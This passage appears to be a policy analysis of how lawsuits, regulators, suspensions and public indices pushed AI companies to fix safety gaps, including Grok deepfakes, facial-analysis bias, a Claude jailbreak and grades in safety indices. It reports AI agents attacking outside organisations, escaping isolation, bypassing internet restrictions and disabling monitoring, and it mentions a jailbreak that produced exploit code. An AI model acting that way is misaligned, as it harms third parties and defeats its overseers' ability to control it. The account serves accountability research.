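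California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The total therefore depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order that named the repairs, their dates and the tests would do more to close the gap than a fine.

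Four nonprofits brought a related case in the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Private groups can sue when officials do nothing, but under California's unfair competition law they can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

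California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed its role in the attack, which is quick for a government. It is still unclear whether the pressure has closed the gap. OpenAI promised "more isolated" testing environments and better controls on its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet in October the company reported that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta's suit cited that report against the company. Using the report this way could discourage other developers from being candid, unless courts and regulators visibly treat prompt admissions more leniently than concealment.

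### The case for supervisors

The California investigation began after an attack and led to a dispute over documents. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving officials access before anything goes wrong. Supervisors would review internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees and ask for more information whenever something concerned them. They would have discretion over how to respond, as bank supervisors do.

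Wills would base this on a law that barred developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly collect regular reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. One body would therefore hold most of the powers in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

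He argues that this suits AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. Supervisors can learn before they impose requirements, and can change their approach without new legislation. A developer that shares information and fixes problems promptly can expect lighter treatment. In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, a supervisor could have asked for the assessments before Astra's release instead of learning afterwards that they were missing.

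However, a trigger based on computing power may cover the wrong models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more time to reason, so a smaller model may outperform one that took far more computing power to train. They would instead choose which companies to regulate by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Regulating companies makes follow-up easier, because a gap in a company's monitoring or internal security can outlast any one model, and a supervisor responsible for the whole company could keep the entry open when the model changes.

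Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, a form of regulatory capture. Officials, like embedded evaluators, may grow close to a company's staff, and those who hope for a better-paid job there may hesitate to antagonise it. Governments also have a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but a supervisor would make smaller, less visible decisions about the same companies all year.

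In the repair-or-delay model, access raises the chance that someone notices a missed repair, but capture lowers the chance that anyone acts on it, so a developer might face almost certain discovery and still expect no consequences. Wills thinks public service and real decision-making power can attract capable staff despite lower pay. That may help with recruitment, but it doesn't remove the attraction of a later job in industry.

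Discretion also makes supervisors harder to hold to account. They may treat similar companies differently or demand changes without a good reason, and developers may not know how to comply. When a supervisor gives a company another six months, outsiders can't easily tell whether the supervisor is being patient or has been captured by the industry. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's proposal, accepts that supervisors can have real power with limited oversight. It therefore recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills believes supervision of the largest AI developers meets this test.

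He also warns that supervisors could expand into areas that other regulators handle better, and that hackers would target the secrets supervisors hold. A supervisor that knew about unfixed weaknesses at every major developer would be an especially attractive target. Letting fewer officials see technical details would reduce that danger, but it would also leave fewer colleagues able to spot a bad decision.

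To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to receive the same information as the regulator, join its negotiations with the company, and have the right to bring a case when the regulator did not. Full access would be risky where the information could help someone attack a model or build a weapon. A supervisor could instead give the details to a few cleared outsiders and publish the number of open gaps at each company, how long each had been open, and how many extensions the supervisor had granted.

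## What happened to known gaps in AI products

Some AI companies have fixed a known gap after only bad publicity, while others have left one partly open through months of official investigation. The clearest example of a fix is in facial analysis software, because researchers ran the same test before and after it.

### Facial analysis after Gender Shades

Facial analysis software estimates characteristics such as age or gender from a photograph. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the results in *Gender Shades* in 2018. The products almost never misclassified the gender of lighter-skinned men, but the worst product misclassified more than a third of the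 darker-skinned women.

No law required the companies to improve. Microsoft and IBM said they were working on accuracy, but no company promised to reach a particular error rate by a particular date. The pressure came first from the researchers, who sent each company its results before publication, and then from press coverage that named all three companies.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the updated products in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces whose gender each product got wrong.

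| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named in the first audit) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

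Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the audit released new versions of their products within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the audit had not named, had an error rate for these women in 2018 that was almost as high as that of the worst named product a year earlier.

Nobody had set a standard for judging whether these repairs closed the gap. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but its system still misclassified one in six of them, compared with about one in 400 lighter-skinned men. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, based on photographs it had chosen to resemble the original set. The two tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a reader who had only IBM's figure would have thought the repair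 nearly complete.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming a company makes it repair its product. Two companies are a small comparison group, and the researchers had no 2017 results for either, so both may also have improved from a worse start. The named companies may already have been preparing new versions. They also knew the researchers would use official portraits of politicians, and could have improved their results on those more than on ordinary snapshots.

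Amazon and Kairos could also have read *Gender Shades* and tested their own software for the same flaw. Their high error rates suggest that public knowledge of a flaw puts little pressure on a company until someone shows the flaw in its own product.

*Actionable Auditing* then named Amazon, which disputed the test, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a particular person, which was what police customers wanted. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Those decisions concerned surveillance and policing more than error rates, and the audits were at most one cause among several.

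Microsoft had done best in the retest, but in 2022 it began to withdraw the feature that guessed gender. Withdrawing the feature prevents further errors, but it also means no one can find out whether the repair would have lasted through later versions.

### Grok's sexualised images

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (2026), news organisations reported in late December 2025 and early January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated and publicly posted millions of sexually explicit deepfakes of real people. Users of X, a social network under the same ownership as xAI, could give Grok a photograph of someone and ask it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images depicted child sexual abuse.

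Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Under Britain's Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). In the most serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block a site.

xAI tightened Grok in stages. It first limited the generation and editing of images, and then on 14 January it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to all users of X, including paying subscribers. X also promised to block people from generating such pictures through Grok on X in places where they are illegal.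 A geographical block is a weak safeguard, as Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, points out, because users can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Ofcom welcomed the changes and kept its investigation open.

Nine reporters then tested the fix, as described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. Grok complied with 29 of 43 more prompts on 27 and 28 January, according to the full results in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized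 images*.

Grok's rate of compliance fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. The first round also began on the day xAI announced its restrictions, which may not have reached every user by then. X and xAI wouldn't say whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Some of the apparent refusals were also doubtful, because Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times and often returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else instead.

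Reuters' reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same prompts they had given Grok, and all three declined every time. That result answers a developer who might object that no image generator can tell a harmless edit from a humiliating one. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test can't show how Grok handled the most serious requests.

By the time of Reuters' tests, xAI's restrictions had reduced the flood of sexualised pictures from Grok's public account on X, but the chatbot still made them when someone asked it privately. A record that listed the public account, the private chatbot and the separate website would have shown that the gap was still open or untested in two of the three.

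Ofcom's powers were similarly limited. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it decided in February that xAI fell outside its investigation of X. It also published an explanation of the limits of the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI chatbots. It could examine Grok as a feature of X but had much less power over the same chatbot on Grok's own website. In February and March, Ofcom staff used the regulator's own accounts and devices to test how X and Grok behaved. The October update to Ofcom's case page gives no results from that test, so Reuters' figures, which cover only January, remain the best public measurement of the fix.

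### Further promises about Grok

X's safety team said in April, after an NBC report, that it did not allow users to create explicit deepfakes without consent or to undress real people with its tools. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of the US Congress. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the material disappeared soon after WIRED asked about it, and that neither X nor xAI answered the questions.

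WIRED's findings are limited evidence of recurrence because Grok.com hides the dates of its images. Some could predate the January restrictions, though others had surfaced on X only days earlier. The findings do show that xAI was still hosting such images five months after its promise, and had either not found them itself or found them and left them up. Deleting the examples a journalist listed also does not prevent new ones. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) added that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

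Clubic also reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. The financial incentive to fix Grok is smaller than that sum suggests, because much of a company's liability comes from images it has already produced, and a better safeguard would not reduce that part. Only the risk of new claims gives the company a financial reason to finish the repair.

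Canada's privacy commissioner finished his own investigation in the same week of June. He concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law and that the safeguards were still insufficient. He recommended that X suspend the function until it had comprehensive protection. The companies accepted some of his recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. But they rejected his findings, saying they had already removed illegal content and restricted what users could do, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

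The Privacy Commissioner of Canada issued his findings five months after he opened the case, and xAI was free to disregard them because he has no power to compel a company to comply. His office used the case to ask for fines and the power to issue orders.

### Ofcom's investigation since October

On 14 October Ofcom announced that it would concentrate on whether X had met its duties over illegal content, which include intimate images made or shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had also found that, in certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could still open pornography that X's age checks were meant to block. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom told it about the fault. Ofcom then stopped assessing X's duties to protect children, without ruling on whether X had broken them, and reserved the right to return to the subject.

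Persuasion worked quickly here. The fault was narrow, X presumably knew how to fix it, and Ofcom already had a formal investigation open, with a possible fine of a tenth of X's revenue. Saving time on this issue also leaves Ofcom more staff for the images that prompted the case. But the public has only Ofcom's description of the repair, without test results, and no finding to cite if the fault returns. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported that Ofcom would keep monitoring the age checks, which is sensible after a closure of this kind.

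Ofcom also disclosed that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had further restricted the standalone chatbot. The company had introduced measures to stop people in Britain from using it to view, generate or share pornographic content, and had barred its companion characters from sexually explicit conversation. These restrictions go further than the January changes and apply to the part of the product where Reuters had found the failures. But a bikini picture that humiliates a colleague isn't pornography, so even a perfect pornography filter could allow most of the requests that the reporters made. Someone would need to rerun their prompts to learn whether the new measures block them.

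By early December, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding against X, and the European Commission, which opened its own investigation on 26 January, had not reached a decision. Vergnolle thinks the Commission has a strong case because X has filed three annual risk reports under EU law and none of them assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. X's reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

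Since 2 December, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that undress people without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta to make sure they don't offer banned apps. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones. Her point is fair, but the new ban applies to the image tool itself, while the older law applies to the platform. Ofcom's difficulty with the standalone chatbot suggests that this difference matters.

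xAI has reported several fixes to Grok. Outsiders have partly confirmed one of them, and nobody has shown that any has lasted. Investigations in Britain and the EU have led to no fines or rulings after eleven months.

### X's first quarterly report

In May 2026 X made a separate set of quantified promises to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content that users post on X. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom had confirmed these promises were unrelated to the Grok investigation. Newspapers covered both matters together in October because Ofcom announced them together, so a careless reader could mistake good news about one for good news about the other.

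X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and to review at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. It also agreed to talk to expert organisations about its reporting system, because some of them had reported content and had not learned whether X received their reports. If an account was reported for posting illegal terrorist content and was run by or for a banned terrorist group, X would block British users from accessing it. Ofcom accepted these commitments and required X to submit performance data every quarter for a year.

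X met both time targets in its first report, but in its October update (2026) Ofcom described continuing concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content. Ofcom had also received mixed accounts of X's dealings with the experts, and it was still assessing whether X had broken the law.

Both can be true, because the targets measure how soon X looks at a report. A reviewer who opened every report within an hour but wrongly left the posts up would still have an excellent average. The targets also cover only reports made through X's dedicated British tool, so they don't count illegal posts that nobody reports or that people report another way.

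Even as measures of speed, the targets allow long delays. Suppose users sent X 1,000 reports in a quarter. If X reviewed 850 of them after six hours and the other 150 after five days, the average wait would be about 23 hours, and X would meet both targets.

Better targets would cover what happens after the review. Ofcom could take a random sample of reported posts, have its own staff judge which were illegal, and publish the share that X had removed and how long each had stayed up. Some of this information may come from the detailed figures it demanded in February from X, Meta and TikTok on how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demand in court, with X complaining that it would cost millions of pounds, and lost on 30 October, as The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* reported.

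The quarterly reports still helped. X reviewed reports faster than it had earlier in the year, and Ofcom had a fixed date for comparing X's results with its promise. Ofcom also declined to treat meeting the agreed measure as proof that the underlying problem was solved. The remaining reports in the twelve-month period will show whether X keeps up the pace after the publicity around the first one.

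### AI agents that acted without permission

The gap behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was more dangerous and harder to define. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files during a test in which they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI therefore had to repair both the barriers around its agents and its ability to notice when those barriers failed.

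In early August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model where that work did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

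OpenAI paused training before any regulator had ordered it to, even though pausing sets a company back in a close race. But a pause contains a fault without repairing it, and the date training restarts doesn't show whether the new controls work. Finding that out requires testing them on agents that are actively trying to escape.

The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a much broader pause that covered other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. It said it would restart training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

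Whether the September incident was a recurrence depends on how one describes the original gap. It was a new and much milder fault if the entry read "agents in cyber tests can attack other companies", but if the entry read "agents can reach systems that OpenAI has closed to them", the gap had returned within four weeks of the largest run's restart. The broader description seems better, because the harm an agent does after getting out depends partly on luck. OpenAI deserves some credit for its second response, since it disclosed the incident within days and stopped far more work than it had in August.

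News agencies disagreed about what the second pause was meant to fix. The Press Trust of India linked it to the incident of 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The two problems might need different fixes, so an announcement that training had restarted would be hard to interpret unless OpenAI also said which failures it had tested for and what result it had required.

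British government testing also suggests that barriers that contained one model may not contain its successor. The AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on a target outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count successful attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill. Customers also use Astra with the filters on.

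In late September, OpenAI did shelve the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of a working safeguard than either pause, because the company gave up a planned release in response to a specific failed test.

Anthropic had a similar gap. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. A later disclosure doesn't by itself show that the August measures failed, because companies often find old incidents when they search old records,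 and it is a good sign when they disclose more incidents for this reason.

In early December there was still no good evidence that OpenAI had closed its gap. The company had admitted in October that agents could disable monitoring, which undermines any repair that relies on staff noticing a problem. No court had yet ruled on California's lawsuit. Five months after the attack, the process for introducing the controls that companies promised at the White House talks had yet to be announced.

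### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took the opposite approach by cutting off users' access to a product until the developer had dealt with a gap. *The AI Landscape* (2026), a newsletter, gives the dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as the most capable model it had offered to the public. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that led the model to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access under export controls, the rules that limit which technology foreigners may obtain.

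Anthropic could not check the citizenship of millions of users, so it had to shut out everyone, including Americans. The suspension lasted 19 days. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. At first, customers could use only half their normal weekly allowance. Mythos 5, a related model, stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

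This was far quicker than anything that happened to Grok. Under the suspension, Anthropic no longer benefited from delay, since each week without a repair cost it another week of revenue from its best model. The order also protected the public during the repair, because nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was unavailable.

The short suspension shows that Anthropic could build an acceptable safeguard quickly, but not that the safeguard will last. The reported 99 per cent block rate applies to one technique, and people who look for jailbreaks will respond to a new filter by trying others. The newsletter also doesn't report who measured the rate or how many attempts they made. Even if the figure is right, a persistent attacker may get through. At a block rate of exactly 99 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least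 once.

Pressure to return quickly may even favour a narrow repair. A filter for one known technique is faster to build and easier to demonstrate than training that makes a model resist a whole family of attacks. A company losing money every day has good reason to choose the filter, and officials under pressure from thousands of angry customers have a reason to accept it. Nineteen days is too short a period to judge whether Anthropic's safeguard was good or poor.

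The Fable 5 and Grok cases also differ too much to rank the two kinds of pressure fairly. The Commerce Department was dealing with a single demonstrated technique, while Ofcom is examining how a social network handles illegal content in general. Anthropic also had much more to lose from defying its own government than xAI had from disappointing a Canadian commissioner.

Such an order is also a crude tool. This one cut off every business that had built the model into its work, over a fault that most of them would never have exploited. A government could use such orders for a few grave dangers, but hardly for an age check that fails in rare conditions.

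Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It could help governments reserve suspension for the worst cases and allow reasonable time to fix the rest. It could also correct the main weakness of the Fable 5 episode if each rating came with a schedule of retests. A regulator could then restore access after the first successful test, provided that an outside tester tried new techniques three months later and repeated the original technique on the next model before its release.

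## Repeated public scoring and what companies changed

The Commerce Department got Anthropic to fix a safety gap quickly because it could cut off access to a product. Few safety gaps get that much official attention, and a public index takes fewer resources to keep pressure on many companies at once. Its publishers score every company on the same questions, recommend fixes, and score the companies again in the next edition, so anyone can see which ones acted.

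An index carries no penalty, so its readers have to put pressure on companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) hope *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* will influence companies directly and through policymakers, journalists, customers and investors. Employees can use a low score to argue for work that their managers have put off. But the pressure may fade once a company is no longer ranked near the bottom. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from an excellent one.

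### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. The first gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*.

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains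 closest to their own fields, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

The table compares the results with those of the two previous editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
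|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (previously Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
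| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | F (0.33) |

The seven companies that appear in all three editions averaged 1.40 in July 2025, 1.64 in December 2025 and 1.47 in July 2026, so they lost most of their early gain.

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C makes its decline look larger than it was. Its score fell by only 0.03 points, but that took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more, by 0.07 points, but its grade stayed at C. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its written results. If four experts graded each domain, one expert lowering one grade by one step, such as from B to B-, would reduce a company's overall score by about 0.013. Two or three such changes would account for OpenAI's decline, and since December two experts had left the panel and one had joined. OpenAI's domain grades changed more than its overall score, but the changes partly cancelled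 out, with lower grades in risk assessment, governance and information sharing and higher ones in current harms and existential safety.

Meta's gain of 0.22 points is too large to dismiss in this way. The company had published a more detailed safety framework, run more tests of its models, and offered bug bounties that covered catastrophic risks. Its grades rose in four domains but fell in current harms, where the Institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use. However, Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth exaggerates the improvement. It would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that.

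DeepSeek's record is a reason to be cautious about all these scores. Its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, yet the company had no published safety framework in any of the three editions. The December edition noted that its employees had begun to speak more openly about severe risks, which may explain part of the rise. The rest could easily come from changes in the panel, the evidence or the experts' mood.

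### What became of the recommendations

The overall grades combine too many things to show whether a company closed a particular gap. The Institute also gives each company a short list of recommendations, and the next edition often contains enough information to check whether the company followed them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the December edition, presents the recommendations as ways for companies to improve both their safety practices and their scores.

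| Recommendation | First made | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish its full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Done. By December it had promised a public version, which it then released. |
| Google DeepMind: publish its full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Not done, though it had shared some details. |
| xAI: bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's | July 2025 | Partly done. It published a framework, which the panel graded D, against B- for Anthropic's and C+ for OpenAI's. |
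| Z.ai: publish the framework it had promised in Seoul | July 2025 | Not done |
| DeepSeek: write and publish a framework | July 2025 | Not done |
| Meta: complete the index's survey | December 2025 | Done |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: make the danger thresholds in their frameworks measurable | December 2025 | Not done. The Institute repeated the advice to all three. |
| OpenAI: lobby less against state AI safety laws | December 2025 | Not done, in the experts' view. They criticised its changing positions on state bills and its connection to a political fund. |

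The companies had little time to act on some of this advice. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition less than four months after it published the July recommendations. But the July 2025 advice was almost a year old by the latest edition. The Institute had advised four companies to publish a full whistleblowing policy, and only Anthropic had done so.

The two completed items in the table required a company to publish a policy or fill in a questionnaire. Measurable thresholds would have committed a company to act on a particular test result. None of the three leading developers adopted such thresholds to the Institute's satisfaction. Thresholds are also harder to write, because nobody knows exactly which test result corresponds to an unacceptable danger.

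Some completed items may also have changed little in practice. Whistleblowing policies are supposed to let employees report dangers without losing their jobs, but even the best published ones scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and checking that the system works. The panel thought several companies' treatment of employees didn't match their policies, and singled out Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. xAI's framework had a similar weakness. Euronews (2025) reported that reviewers found it narrow and unclear about what would trigger safeguards. The following July, the panel still found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model.

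The Institute's own follow-up is also incomplete. It didn't repeat its whistleblowing advice to Google DeepMind and xAI in the next two editions' short lists of recommendations, although neither company had published a policy. In December it told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm to users, but it left that advice off both companies' lists in July 2026. The full index still covers these subjects, but someone who reads only the recommendations can't tell whether the Institute considered a problem solved or had found more urgent ones. The Institute could fix this by listing every earlier recommendation with its current status.

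Companies can fairly object to some of the indicators. One gives credit for answering the Institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence from the Institute's own campaign. A company could have good safeguards and still disagree with that call. The experts also rely mostly on public documents, which they cannot verify. Mistral, which came last, had not answered the survey or published a framework, and the Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them.

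### Weaker promises and better grades

The latest edition's most serious finding about commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic changed its pledge in its February policy rewrite. OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors did. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the panel judged that Meta had also retreated from its pledge.

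One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- between December and July. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, and OpenAI's stayed at C+. Only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

The panel gave Anthropic credit for detailed definitions, an executive responsible for the policy, and provisions for outside review. The four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, but none measures whether it has kept the promises in its previous framework. A developer can therefore improve its grade by writing a fuller document while removing its most burdensome commitment. The Institute noticed the change and asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse it, but readers who look only at the grades would think that Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks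 had simply improved.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they wanted developers to share more information. They also planned to change the indicators as AI changed, and those changes later made progress harder to measure.

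| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information. |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports. |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers collected information on the other six. |

The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that an index can change what companies do. The researchers asked companies to report on every indicator, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new, even though only seven months had passed. Because companies published this information in reports written for the index, they probably would not have released all of it then without the index.

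Most of the changes were in what the companies disclosed. Several reported, for example, that they did not use human workers to create training data. This is useful to know, but their practices may have been the same the year before.

By December 2025 the average had fallen back by 17 points, partly because the test was harder. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically tried to improve in training. A few rules became more lenient. For example, a company that rented its computing power and didn't know how much energy it had used could earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

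The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were scored for the first time. The first two averaged 29, and xAI got 14. Without these three, the 2025 average would have been about 46, so they account for roughly five points of the 17-point drop. The departure of other companies from the index may also have affected the average.

But companies scored in both years also did worse. Between 2024 and 2025 Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Anthropic did not submit reports in 2025, which probably lowered their scores somewhat. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports. Of the six companies in all three editions, they were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

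Wan and colleagues do not score the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules, which would be necessary to show how much of this was a real retreat. They do identify some information that companies had stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training its 2024 model, but not its 2025 model. The company was still much more open overall than in 2023, scoring 66 in 2025 compared with 25 two years earlier.

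Cooperation with the index had also weakened. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025, although the researchers approached more companies. One that declined said its staff were too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells mainly to businesses, though the three highest scorers all do. One of those three, IBM, scored 95 points, which suggests that companies could make most of the missing disclosures, though IBM's models and competitive position differ from OpenAI's.

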